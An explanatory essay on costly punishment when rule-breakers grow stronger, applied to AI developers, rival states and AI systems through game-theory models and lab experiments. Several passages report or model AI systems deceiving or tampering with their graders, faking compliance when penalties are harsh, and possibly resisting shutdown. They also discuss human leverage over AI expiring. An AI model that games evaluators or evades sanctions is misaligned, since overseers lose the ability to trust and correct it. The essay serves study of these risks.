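# Punishing AI Actors That Grow Stronger by Defecting

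## Costly punishment and unequal strength

Costly punishment means accepting a loss to impose a loss on someone who has broken a shared rule. Economists and evolutionary biologists study it because it may explain how groups keep cooperating when each member could gain by cheating. In many of their models and experiments, every member has the same power to punish. That assumption fits AI development badly, because a developer that ignores safety rules may become richer or more capable by doing so, and therefore harder to punish.

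Suppose five companies agree to run the same three-month safety tests on every new AI model before they release it. One skips the tests, releases first, and wins customers who would otherwise have gone to the other four. It spends the income on lawyers and on computing power for its next model. Two years later a government decides to act. By then the company can contest a fine in court for years, and if it loses, it can pay the fine out of a month's revenue. Some of its customers are hospitals and ministries that would prefer the government not to act against it.

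The company in this example is a defector, an actor that breaks a shared rule for private gain. The government is the enforcer, which uses its own resources to punish the defector. Enforcers can also be rival companies or groups of states, and the defector can be a state or, in some of the literature, an AI system.

### Social dilemmas and the price of a sanction

The five companies face a social dilemma, in which each has a private reason to defect but all end up worse off if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had pairs of volunteers play the best-known version, the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 1 unit each per round, two defectors earned nothing, and a lone defector earned 3 while the partner lost 2. A player therefore earned more in any single round by defecting,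 whatever the partner did.

Whether an AI race has this structure depends on how dangerous carelessness is. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled a race in which developers who take precautions advance one step per round and developers who ignore them advance *s* steps, with *s* greater than 1. A careless winner loses everything with probability *p*. If the final prize is much larger than the income earned during the race, the race is a dilemma when *p* lies between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or roughly 33 to 78 percent for *s* = 1.5. Within that range everyone would do better if all took precautions, but developers who imitate whoever earns most tend to stop taking them. At higher risks developers come to take precautions without intervention, while at lower risks the group as a whole earns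 more by skipping them, though the model counts only losses to the developers themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so in practice the range in which skipping precautions is collectively bad probably starts lower.

Punishment can make defection unprofitable if the fine is large enough. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, punishing cost 1 unit and removed 1 unit from the partner if the punisher was "weak" or 4 if the punisher was "strong", giving fee-to-fine ratios of 1:1 and 1:4. A lone defector earns 3 where cooperation would have earned 1. A fine of 1 leaves the defector with 2, still more than cooperation would have earned, while a fine of 4 leaves the defector at −1. In both cases the punisher pays the 1-unit fee on top of the 2 units already lost to the defection.

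The ratios stayed fixed for the whole game. Han and colleagues made a similar choice. In their model, a safe developer can slow a careless rival by slowing itself, and both effects stay constant over time, so a developer that has skipped precautions for fifty rounds is as easy to slow as one that has skipped them once. They describe the model as minimal, and it is a reasonable starting point, but it can't represent a defector that becomes harder to punish.

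Somebody also has to pay for the sanction, but everyone who keeps the rule benefits when a defector starts complying again, including those who contributed nothing. So a company that runs its safety tests and leaves the lawsuit to others does better than one that runs the tests and also sues. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (2017) describes this second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone prefers that somebody else pay to punish, and nobody punishes if they all act on that preference.

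The problem may be less general than it sounds. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) analyses repeated games among the same players and finds that punishing serves the punisher's own interest under a wide range of conditions, because a fine makes cooperation more attractive to the target and the punisher shares in the benefits. But this argument assumes that the target responds to the fine, so a punisher gains nothing by fining a defector strong enough to ignore it.

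The number of defectors matters too, because the cost of punishment generally rises with the number of individuals punished, as Bone, Silva and Raihani (2014) note in *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties*. Each defector may also mean one fewer punisher, and in the model in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010), the total cost of punishing a single free-rider rises as the number of punishers falls.

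There is some evidence that defection spreads. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe option worth one step of progress and an unsafe option worth one and a half. Participants were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so. They were also more likely to choose it when they were behind, but the evidence for this effect was weaker, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both findings are exploratory, and the results did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses about the level of risk and personal attitudes to risk. If companies behave like these participants, leaving one defector unpunished could soon lead others to defect.

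### The alignment tax

Skipping a safety rule gives an actor an advantage only if following it would mean giving up speed, money or capability. This sacrifice is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the computing and time that safety measures take up, which slows development. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) adds that a higher tax gives actors a stronger incentive to avoid it. Its extreme case is a proposal to build nothing more capable than 2010-level AI, which many actors would ignore because more capable systems are so useful.

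Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out how such a tax becomes a difference in growth. In their evolutionary model, AI systems multiply through training and deployment. "Aligned" systems spend a fraction *c* of their resources on a service to humans, while "self-directed" systems put everything into their own replication. In an ordinary cycle, a self-directed system leaves *m* successors and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*), so the gap compounds over repeated cycles. For example, if the tax is 10 percent and the model's other forces are ignored, a self-directed line that starts out equal to an aligned one will be almost three times as large after ten cycles, since 1/0.9¹⁰ is about 2.9.

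Biologists would call this a selective advantage. It requires no intention, because the lines that avoid the tax have more left to grow with. Something similar could happen among companies if investors and customers reward speed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may face competitive disadvantages. A sanction has to take away at least as much as the defector saved to cancel the advantage. In the simplest case that Lo and Zhao consider, where humans can tell the two kinds of system apart without error, selection favours alignment only when the penalty removes a larger fraction of successors than *c*.

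Some safety measures hardly slow a developer down. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) presents a method that adds synthetic data to the ordinary training mix and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities, so a developer that skipped this step would hardly grow faster. The worry that defectors gain strength therefore applies mainly to measures that slow developers more, such as long test periods or limits on the size of training runs.

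### Three pairings of enforcer and defector

A government usually starts out much stronger than a company it sanctions. It has courts and police funded by taxes, which removes much of the second-order free-rider problem. But it can lose the political ability to act. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI development, including the political influence of AI companies and society's dependence on their products. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judges company influence to be reversible and dependence to be difficult to reverse.

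Rival states have no higher authority to turn to. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes this point about AI agreements and also calls verification impossible, because AI is software that developers can copy, modify and train in secret. Barnett gives reasons to think this is too pessimistic. A relatively small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors would have something physical to count. Barnett seems more convincing about large training runs. He is just as pessimistic about finished models, since a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The second-order problem is also at its worst between states, because each would like another to bear the lost trade or the risk of conflict from punishing.

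The remaining pairing sets human institutions against AI systems. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical system whose goal is to make paperclips and which can either buy or steal the zinc it needs from humans. If it steals, humans must either tolerate the theft or pay to sanction it, and they may tolerate some thefts because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. The second-order problem takes a new form in the model by Lo and Zhao, where people who take the trouble to reward only well-behaved AI systems create a benefit that others can enjoy without making the same effort.

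It is far from clear that today's AI systems respond to punishment at all. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that most of them have no lasting interest in their own future that a penalty could threaten, and that giving them one could teach them to resist shutdown or conceal defects. But sanctions can also work by changing which systems spread, even if no system learns from them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, counts any loss to a misaligned variant as a sanction, including being retired by its developer or losing customers. Evidence about fines on companies, whose directors do care about the future, may therefore have little bearing on AI systems.

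### Four ways strength protects a defector

*Hypocrisy and Corruption* (Eldakar, Kammeyer and colleagues, 2018) presents an evolutionary model based on the assumption that powerful individuals can more easily punish others and escape punishment themselves. An AI developer or AI system could escape punishment in at least four ways.

A defector that has grown stronger can resist a sanction and escape some or all of it. Companies do this in court, and a state might do it by hiding its data centres. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, so an enforcer who waits until training is over will have a much harder search. AI systems might resist by deceiving whoever evaluates them. Lo and Zhao point to a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering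 with the system that graded them.

Harsher penalties do not necessarily reduce resistance. In one numerical example by Lo and Zhao, real compliance reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking compliance reduces it by 15 percent, and evaluators misjudge one case in ten. Real compliance is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Above that range, the risk of being penalized by mistake is so damaging to honest systems that faking becomes the better strategy.

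A defector can also be strong enough to absorb the full sanction without changing its behavior. A fine of 10 million dollars might close a start-up, but a company that earns that much in an hour would barely be affected. Mohseni's bargaining model captures this by measuring the harm humans can do to an AI as a fraction of what the AI can produce, so a harm of fixed size becomes a smaller fraction as the AI grows more capable.

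Punishers give something up to punish, and they lose more if the target retaliates. Bone and colleagues describe earlier work on cleaner fish, in which the larger males punish females for cheating and the females never strike back. They also cite a field study of littering, where fear of retaliation was the most common reason people gave for not confronting someone who littered. The strong can easily punish the weak, but an enforcer facing a defector that has outgrown it is the weaker party.

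Finally, a defector can make others depend on it, so that punishing it hurts the enforcer or the enforcer's own public. A company whose software runs hospitals has this protection even if it is neither rich nor aggressive. Dependence can also help the enforcer. Mohseni treats an AI's need for human labour and infrastructure, and the losses humans can impose on it, as the two sources of human leverage. If enforcers control an input the defector needs, such as advanced chips, this chokepoint can keep the defector vulnerable even after it has become rich.

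### Whether the ability to sanction expires

If defection makes an actor stronger, and stronger actors are more burdensome to punish, enforcers may eventually lose the ability to sanction a defector. One way to make this precise is to define a strength ratio *R* as the defector's strength divided by the combined strength of those willing to sanction it. *R* rises when the defector grows and also when a member of the coalition drops out. The enforcement window is the period in which enforcers are both able and willing to bear the burden of an effective sanction. The question is whether an unpunished defector will raise *R* enough to end this window, and how long that would take.

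Either link in the argument can fail. Skipping safety measures may save a defector too little for it to pull ahead, or the defector may have an accident and lose more than it saved. A chokepoint may limit the cost of punishing even a very strong defector. If the enforcers grow as fast as the defector, *R* never rises.

Several recent works nonetheless lean towards the view that human leverage over AI will expire, with different degrees of support. Mohseni assumes that this leverage shrinks as AI capability grows, and defends the assumption but does not derive it from the model. Barnett reasons from particular technical and political developments, and warns that governments may be unable to tell when they are about to pass the point of no return. Lo and Zhao come closest to deriving a limit. In their model, AI systems occasionally suffer a shared failure, after which humans can choose which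 ones to restore. Alignment remains worthwhile for the AI systems because they could otherwise lose that help. With a 2 percent chance of failure per cycle and an alignment tax of 10 percent, alignment stops being worthwhile once the AI systems' capacity to restore themselves reaches about a fifth of humans' capacity to do so, however accurately humans direct their help. With these numbers, humans would lose this form of leverage long before the two sides were equally strong.

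## Why stronger defectors cost more to punish

An enforcer bears the cost of every attempt to punish a defector, including the attempts that fail. A stronger defector defeats more attempts, so each success costs the enforcer more even if the cost of an attempt stays the same. The size of the increase depends on how strength affects the outcome, which economists and military theorists have modeled with several formulas. These formulas compare two sides at a single moment, regardless of how one of them became stronger.

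### The contest success function

The economist Gordon Tullock devised the standard formula to study groups that compete for government favours. Economists call it a contest success function. If *E* is the enforcer's strength and *D* the defector's, the chance that a sanction succeeds is

*E*ᵐ / (*E*ᵐ + *D*ᵐ)

The exponent *m* sets how much strength affects the outcome. At *m* = 0 strength makes no difference and each side wins half the time, while at high values even a slightly stronger side nearly always wins. Hirshleifer (1989) notes in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the result can be either a probability of winning or a share of the prize, and that the idea applies to lawsuits and strikes as well as wars. For a fine, the result could be the chance that a court upholds it or the fraction that survives an appeal.

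Suppose an enforcer of strength 2 can keep bringing similar cases, each with the same chance of success. The average number of attempts per success is 1 divided by that chance, or 1 + *R*ᵐ, where *R* is the strength ratio *D*/*E*. If *m* = 1 and the defector's strength rises from 1 to 4, the chance of success falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the expected cost of one success rises from 1.5 to 3 times the cost of an attempt. If *m* = 2, the chance falls from 4/5 to 1/5 and the expected cost rises from 1.25 to 5 times the cost of an attempt. The table gives more illustrative values for the same enforcer.

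| Defector's strength | *R* | Cost per success, *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

High decisiveness helps enforcers while they are stronger than the defector and hurts them once they are weaker. With *m* = 10, a successful sanction takes an average of 1.1 attempts against a defector 20 percent weaker than the enforcer and 10.3 attempts against one 25 percent stronger. So when strength is very decisive, an enforcer that needs few attempts to punish a defector may still have only a small margin of safety.

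The chance that punishment succeeds affects both deterrence and the fee-to-fine ratio. A defector that expects to escape four fines out of five will ignore any fine smaller than five times what it gains by defecting. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, strong punishers paid 1 unit to remove 4, and their punishment never failed. If it had succeeded only one time in five, they would have removed an average of 0.8 units for each unit spent, which is worse than the weak punishers' 1:1 ratio.

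Strength here means strength in the particular contest, which need not match size or wealth. Hirshleifer mentions multiplying each side's resources by a coefficient for how effective they are. A regulator with clear evidence and a well-drafted law might get three times as much from each lawyer as the company does, so a nominal strength of 2 would count as 6. The paper gives no value of *m* for lawsuits, so the table can only show how the cost of punishment would change under different assumed values.

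Hirshleifer's main argument is that success may depend on the difference between the two sides' strengths rather than their ratio. In the alternative formula, the enforcer's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*D* − *E*))), where *k* replaces *m*. This matters when both sides are strong. If *k* = 0.5, an enforcer of strength 2 needs 3.7 attempts per success against a defector of strength 4, but an enforcer of strength 4 needs 8.4 against a defector of strength 8. The ratio formula would give the same number of attempts in both cases, because *R* is 2 in each.

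Under the difference formula, one side may also give up. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the two sides are equally effective, but the prize is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The side with more at stake spends about 66 and wins 93 percent of the time, and the other does best by spending nothing. This can't happen with the ratio formula, because if one side spent nothing, the other could win with a tiny effort, and the first side would then do better by spending a little too.

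An AI company defending its main product may well care more about a case than an agency with fifty others, and the agency might then reasonably drop it. If a government feared a catastrophe, it would have more at stake than the company, and the company might be the one to back down. Hirshleifer suggests that the ratio formula suits contests with full information and nowhere to hide, while the difference formula suits contests with refuges, poor information and victors who tire. The difference formula therefore seems to better fit action against a state that hides its data centres.

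### Many weak enforcers against one strong target

The strength ratio *R* uses the combined strength of everyone willing to sanction the defector, so it depends on how strengths combine. Ten enforcers of strength 1 might have a combined strength of 10, or much more than 10 if they can all act at once. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked on the military version of this problem during the First World War, and his two laws of combat lead to different answers.

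*Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) derives both laws from the rate at which each side loses fighters. In the linear law, combat is a series of duels along a line. Both sides have the same number of fighters engaged, so the ratio of losses depends only on individual skill, and a side's fighting strength is its skill multiplied by its numbers. In the square law, everyone can attack at once, so each side inflicts losses in proportion to its own numbers, and its fighting strength is its skill multiplied by the square of its numbers.

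Ten enforcers of strength 1 have a combined strength of 10 under the linear law and 100 under the square law, and a single defector needs to be that strong to match them. If they fight one at a time, the defector has to survive ten duels in a row. If they attack together, it takes ten times as much damage per minute as it would from one of them, and it still has ten opponents to wear down. It could match them by dealing ten times as much damage as one enforcer and withstanding ten times as much, which gives it a strength of 10 × 10 = 100.

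The advantage disappears if the coalition splits up. Johnson and MacKay give the example of 100 fighters who meet 100 equally skilled opponents in two batches of 50. Under the square law, they beat both batches and have 71 survivors, although a single battle against all 100 would have destroyed both sides. Ten enforcers who fight one after another likewise have a total strength of only 10 × 1², or 10, so a defector of strength 50 would beat them, even though it would lose to all ten at once.

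Each fighter is also safer in a larger force. In a fight to the finish between equally skilled sides, a member of a force that outnumbers its enemy three to one has a 1 in 3 chance of dying under the linear law and about a 1 in 18 chance under the square law. Johnson and MacKay think this safety helps explain why people join dangerous collective attacks. It would also weaken the second-order free-rider problem, because each enforcer has less to fear from joining a large coalition.

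However, the square law has little support from actual battles. Johnson and MacKay report that land and air battles usually come closer to the linear law, partly because the outnumbered side finds ways to stop its enemy from ganging up. In 1867 about a thousand Sioux warriors under Crazy Horse attacked a US Army position held by 26 soldiers and a few civilians. When the warriors charged up a narrow ravine, those in front blocked the fire of those behind, and after several hours they withdrew. An intermediate law is also possible. With an exponent of 1.5, ten enforcers would have about 32 times the fighting strength of one.

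Neither law is likely to describe fines or licences well. Both assume that fighting destroys the losing side's capacity to fight, but a regulator that loses in court can still bring another case next year, even if it has spent much of its budget. An agency with a few hundred staff can also revoke the licence of a company with a hundred thousand, because courts, police and banks will enforce the decision. Counting only the agency's own resources would therefore badly understate its strength. And a sanction works as soon as complying becomes cheaper than resisting, even if the company could keep fighting.

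Sanctions also combine in ways that battles do not. Ten fines of $1 million total $10 million whether they arrive together or a year apart. Embargoes do not add up this way. If nine of ten chip suppliers stop selling to a defector and the tenth can meet all its needs, the embargo achieves almost nothing, however large the nine are.

One part of Lanchester's reasoning probably carries over. A company that faces ten investigations at once has to divide its best lawyers and its executives' time among them, but it can use the same team for each if they come one at a time. This gives enforcers a reason to coordinate, though it doesn't show that ten enforcers acting together are a hundred times as effective as one.

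Lanchester's laws are an extreme case of the contest success function. Hirshleifer points out that in Lanchester's equations the side with more fighting strength always wins, which corresponds to an infinitely large *m*. A success then takes exactly one attempt for any *R* below 1, and no number of attempts is enough when *R* is above 1.

### Coordinated punishment

In the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, each punisher's expected cost falls as more group members punish a defector together. Groups of 18 people interact for about 25 rounds. Cooperating costs a member *c* and produces a benefit *b* that the whole group shares. If *n* members punish a defector, the expected cost to each is *k*/*n*<sup>*a*</sup>. In the main version *a* is 2, so a lone punisher pays *k*, while four punishers pay *k*/16 each, or *k*/4 in total. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles justify this by arguing that a heavily outnumbered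 target is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Before the first round, members can signal that they are willing to punish. Signalling lowers a member's payoff enough that it isn't worthwhile to signal and then not punish. Each punisher has a threshold, the number of others who must signal before they will act. If enough do, the punishers cooperate and punish anyone who defects. Otherwise they defect like everyone else and lose only what they gave up to signal. In later rounds they punish only if enough others punished the last time someone defected.

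This arrangement deals with the problem that the first few punishers in a population usually lose a lot and achieve nothing. The main result is that punishers can spread from very low numbers if the benefit of cooperation is large (four times its cost in the main example) and group members are slightly related, at about the level the researchers estimate for hunter-gatherer bands. Punishers who require up to three other punishers can then spread. A minimum of four punishers in a group of 18 is enough to secure about two thirds of the highest gains from cooperation that larger thresholds would bring.

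Free riders do not displace the punishers. When a group has exactly the minimum number of punishers it needs, each one knows that punishment and cooperation will both end if they withdraw. Such groups have to be common enough to make up for the others, where punishers either signal to no effect or help with punishment that would have happened without them. Over time the population settles into a mix of punishers and people who cooperate to avoid punishment.

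The version with unrelated members is closer to AI governance, since companies and states are not relatives, and it is less encouraging. In that version, a population without punishers is stable, and for suitable thresholds so is a mixed population with many punishers. Punishers can spread only after they exceed a critical frequency. The advantage of numbers is also essential, because if the total cost of punishing someone stayed the same however many joined in (*a* = 1), punishers would have to be much more common before punishment became stable.

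Every defector in the model is equally strong. One way to extend it is to assume that *k* rises in proportion to a defector's strength. With *a* = 2, the number of punishers would then have to rise with the square root of that strength to keep each punisher's cost constant. Four punishers would be enough for an ordinary defector, eight for one four times as strong, and all 17 other members of the group for one about 18 times as strong. Beyond that point the group would have no one left to recruit, and each punisher's cost would start to rise.

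The target may also strike back at individual punishers. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) states the effect of this in its title. Wolff's *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* explains why retaliation can benefit a defector. In the model, groups of three interact repeatedly, and anyone who is punished can retaliate at the same fee-to-fine ratio. Some punishers stop punishing once someone retaliates but keep cooperating as long as at least one other member does. A defector who retaliates once can therefore free-ride on the other two for the rest of the game.

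Whether retaliation is worthwhile depends on how long the game lasts. Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 unit per round, and each unit spent on punishment removes 4 from its target. A defector with two punishers loses 8 units to their fines and spends 2 retaliating against both, for a total loss of 10. Since it saves 1 unit per round by defecting, it comes out ahead if the game is likely to last more than ten rounds. Wolff's players are all equally strong, but if a tougher defector lost only 1 unit to each fine, its total loss would fall to 4, and retaliation would be worthwhile in any game longer than four rounds. AI developers and their regulators expect to deal with each other for many years, which makes early resistance more attractive.

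### The paradox of power

The calculations so far treat strength as fixed, but each side decides how much of its strength to use. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that poorer contestants often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight. If this applied to sanctions, enforcers who had fallen behind a defector could make up some of the difference by committing a larger share of their resources.

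Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, works through the simplest version. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. The two sides then split everything they produce in proportion to what each spent on fighting (the contest success function with *m* = 1). As long as the richer side has less than three times the resources of the poorer, each spends a quarter of their combined resources on fighting. If one side has 20 units and the other 10, each spends 7.5 on fighting. Together they produce 15 and take 7.5 each, so the inequality disappears. The poorer side spends a larger share of its resources on fighting because it produces little itself, and most of what it can gain comes from the other side's production.

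Once the richer side has more than three times as much, the poorer side spends everything on the fight and still cannot match the richer side's spending. The gap narrows even then. If the two sides start with 90 units and 10, a ratio of 9 to 1, the same equations give final incomes in a ratio of about 2.2 to 1. Hirshleifer cites the Vietnam War and the nomadic peoples who preyed on wealthy cities as historical examples. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the idea in the laboratory.

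The paradox fails when strength is decisive enough. If one side starts with three times the other's resources, the model gives equal final incomes at *m* = 1, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1 at *m* = 2, and about 3.7 to 1 at *m* = 4, where the richer side ends up further ahead than it began. The difference formula also weakens the paradox, because a side with less at stake may stop fighting.

Even where the paradox holds, a weaker enforcer keeps the same chance of winning only by spending a larger share of its resources. Suppose an enforcer and a defector have 40 units of resources between them and *m* = 1. Each spends 10 units on the fight whether the enforcer owns 30, 20 or 10, so the enforcer's chance of winning is one half in all three cases. But those 10 units are a third of the enforcer's resources in the first case, half in the second and all of them in the third.

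Few governments could devote even a third of their resources to disciplining one AI company, since they also have to pay for schools and pensions. The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker. A coalition faces the second-order free-rider problem, in which each member prefers to leave the punishing to others, so it will probably fight less hard than its position would justify.

A single company doesn't have this problem, so the paradox may help defectors more than enforcers. A small developer that would have to close without its licence has every reason to spend all it has to keep the licence. Punishing a defector while it is still small could therefore cost more than its size suggests, although a small company also has less to spend.

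## Experiments in which some players can punish harder than others

If punishers lose more by punishing strong defectors than by punishing weak ones, people should hesitate to punish strong defectors, and strong punishers should find it easier to make weak defectors cooperate. Researchers have tested both ideas in laboratory games played for small amounts of real money, and the results support them less than one might expect. In most of these games, though, a strong player can inflict larger losses but is no better at withstanding them, so the games test only part of what makes a real defector hard to punish.

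### Strong and weak players in pairs

Bone and colleagues' 2015 experiment had 120 participants, each randomly made strong, with a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:4, or weak, with a ratio of 1:1. Each participant played one prisoner's dilemma with a partner of the same type and one with a partner of the other type. The games lasted 50 rounds, though participants knew only that the number would be between 20 and 100. In each round, both players could cooperate, defect or sit out, and then choose whether to punish.

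Among players who had cooperated, strong players punished a weak defector 59 percent of the time, and weak players punished a strong defector 31 percent of the time. But weak players punished weak defectors even less often, at 25 percent, though the researchers had predicted the opposite.

Punishment did not make defectors more cooperative. After defecting against a cooperating partner, weak players cooperated in the next round 35 percent of the time if the partner had punished them and 43 percent if not, not a clear difference. Strong players also reacted little to fines from weak partners, cooperating 61 percent of the time after a fine and 59 percent without one. When both players were strong, punishment seemed to backfire, with 22 percent cooperating after a fine and 71 percent without one. Players chose when to punish, so they may have saved their fines for the most stubborn defectors,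 which would exaggerate this gap. Defectors responded more to the partner's own behavior, switching to cooperation 48 percent of the time if the partner had just cooperated and 10 percent if the partner had defected too.

Participants retaliated against strong punishers in a little over a fifth of opportunities, but never against weak ones. There were only 107 opportunities in the whole experiment. Bone and colleagues suggest that people may resent a fine that puts the punisher ahead. A strong player gains 3 units on the target with every fine, while a weak player gains nothing. If companies react similarly, a defector may resist a sanction from a rival developer, which stands to gain customers, more than the same sanction from a regulator.

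One possible reason for the weak effect of punishment was that players could only cooperate fully or not at all, so a defector who was already going to cooperate afterward could not respond to a fine by cooperating more. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) tested this with another 120 participants. Players now chose how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Both earned 1 unit per second until one of them stopped. The first to stop received a bonus of 6 units, which they split if they stopped together. Two players who both chose five seconds earned 8 units each, but if one of them stopped after four, that player earned 10 and the other 4. The researchers also widened the gap in power, so that a strong player's fine removed 6 units.

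This time weak players did hold back from punishing strong partners. The table shows how often players punished a partner who had cooperated less than they had.

| Punisher and target | 2015 experiment | 2016 experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak player, weak partner | 25% | 19% |
| Weak player, strong partner | 31% | 14% |
| Strong player, strong partner | 39% | 30% |
| Strong player, weak partner | 59% | 41% |

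The difference between 19 and 14 percent is small and could come from the wider power gap as easily as from the new way of cooperating. Punishment again did not make targets more cooperative, regardless of either player's strength. Unlike in the first experiment, players retaliated against weak punishers as well as strong ones.

Both experiments give some evidence that the threat of punishment works even when punishment itself doesn't. In the 2015 experiment, weak players cooperated in 77 percent of rounds with a strong partner and 70 percent with a weak one. Strong players cooperated in 84 and 78 percent, respectively. The 2016 experiment showed the same tendency, with weak players choosing a median of 3.3 seconds with strong partners and 2.5 with weak ones. This evidence is more convincing than the comparison of punished and unpunished defectors, because the researchers decided who faced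 a strong partner. It also suggests that enforcers deter somewhat less when they lose the power to impose large fines, though strong players with weak partners still cooperated most of the time.

### One strong punisher in a group

Groups may benefit more from unequal power than pairs do, because a strong member can punish on everyone's behalf. Economists usually study this with a public goods game, in which each player can keep money or pay it into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among all players, including those who paid nothing, so each player is tempted to let the others contribute.

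*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) compared groups whose four members could all punish equally hard with groups in which one member could punish harder than the other three. It used two equal arrangements and four unequal ones, and accounted for differences in the group's average power to punish.

Nikiforakis and colleagues had expected that unequal punishing power could either raise or lower cooperation. A strong member might discipline free riders alone, and the others would know whom to rely on. But that member would have less to fear from the others and might free-ride, and the group would depend on one person's willingness to enforce the rule. In the experiment, unequal groups cooperated and earned about as much as equal ones.

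Strong members punished more than weak ones, but it is less clear whether they took advantage of their position. Nikiforakis and colleagues reported in a 2007 version of the paper that strong members contributed less than weak ones, but in the published version the two contributed similar amounts. Participants never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't retaliate against a particular person.

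Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found a clearer benefit from inequality. They put 216 students into groups of four and reshuffled the groups after each of 30 rounds. Each round, one member could steal 50 units from each of the other three. Any one victim could then pay to recover the money for all three. From round 16 onwards, the thief also lost 60 units if anybody paid. In equal groups, a victim who paid spent 25 units. In unequal groups, the price was 25 for one "strong" victim and 35 for each of the other two.

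Victims in unequal groups mostly left punishment to the strong member. At least one victim punished the thief after 81 percent of thefts, compared with 73 percent in equal groups. Exactly one did so after 66 percent of thefts, compared with 50 percent in equal groups, so unequal groups also spent less money on unnecessary payments. With the 60-unit penalty in place, potential thieves stole 21 percent of the time in unequal groups and 39 percent in equal ones.

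The strong victim paid the same to punish as everyone in the equal groups, and the other two paid more, so cheaper punishment can't explain this improvement. The difference in cost helped because it showed the group who should act. It had a similar effect when acting cost more than the 50 units a victim would get back. Potential thieves stole 41 percent of the time when acting cost the strong victim 55 units and the others 65, compared with 63 percent when it cost everyone 55.

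The thief's strength played no part in this experiment, which limits how far the results apply to powerful defectors. Unequal power probably helps enforcement when the strongest actor follows the rule and hurts it when that actor defects. Suppose one government controls the supply of advanced chips. Other governments may find it easy to agree that it should act against a careless developer abroad. But if the careless developer is its own national champion, the other governments have to act without their strongest member, and perhaps against its opposition.

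One solution is to make power depend on compliance. *Is One Punisher Enough?* describes an experiment in which only the player who had contributed most in a round could punish the others. Cooperation and earnings rose, partly because different players held the role at different times. An AI developer that gains power by skipping safety rules is in the opposite situation.

### Wealth carried from one round to the next

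Gächter, Mengel and colleagues (2017), in *Growth and inequality in public good provision*, built a game in which free riders gain power. Players in groups of four started with 20 tokens each and played a public goods game for 10 or 15 rounds. The experimenters multiplied the common fund by 1.5 before dividing it. In some groups, members could also pay 1 token to remove 3 from someone else. Unlike in the usual version, the tokens a player held at the end of one round became that player's budget for contributing and punishing in the next.

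Suppose three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. After one round, each contributor has 22.5 tokens and the free rider has 42.5. The contributors would have to spend about 14 tokens, or 21 percent of their combined wealth, to remove all the free rider's tokens. If everyone continued this way and nobody punished, they would have to spend 73 percent after ten rounds. The free rider could remove all of any one contributor's tokens by spending 18 percent of its own wealth after the first round, or 5 percent after the tenth. Actual participants behaved less consistently, but the example shows how the game can make a free rider both harder to punish and better able to retaliate.

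The 296 participants in the main versions of the game contributed more when punishment was possible. In the ten-round games, they contributed about 60 percent of their tokens with punishment, while contributions without it settled at about 35 percent. But the median group finished those games with 143 tokens with punishment and 299 without. The average was higher with punishment (540 against 440) because a few groups did extremely well, although several others ended with nothing. In the 15-round games, groups averaged 713 tokens with punishment and 1,503 without. This difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another.

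The rule that carried wealth forward probably explains much of the disappointing result. Gächter and colleagues compared their groups with participants in Bonn who had played a similar game but received a fresh 20 tokens every round. Punishment raised earnings in the Bonn game. When wealth carries over, a fine also destroys what those tokens would have earned later. In a fully cooperating group, a token lost at the end of the first round would have grown to 38 tokens by the end of the tenth. Most real fines are less wasteful, because a government keeps the money it collects.

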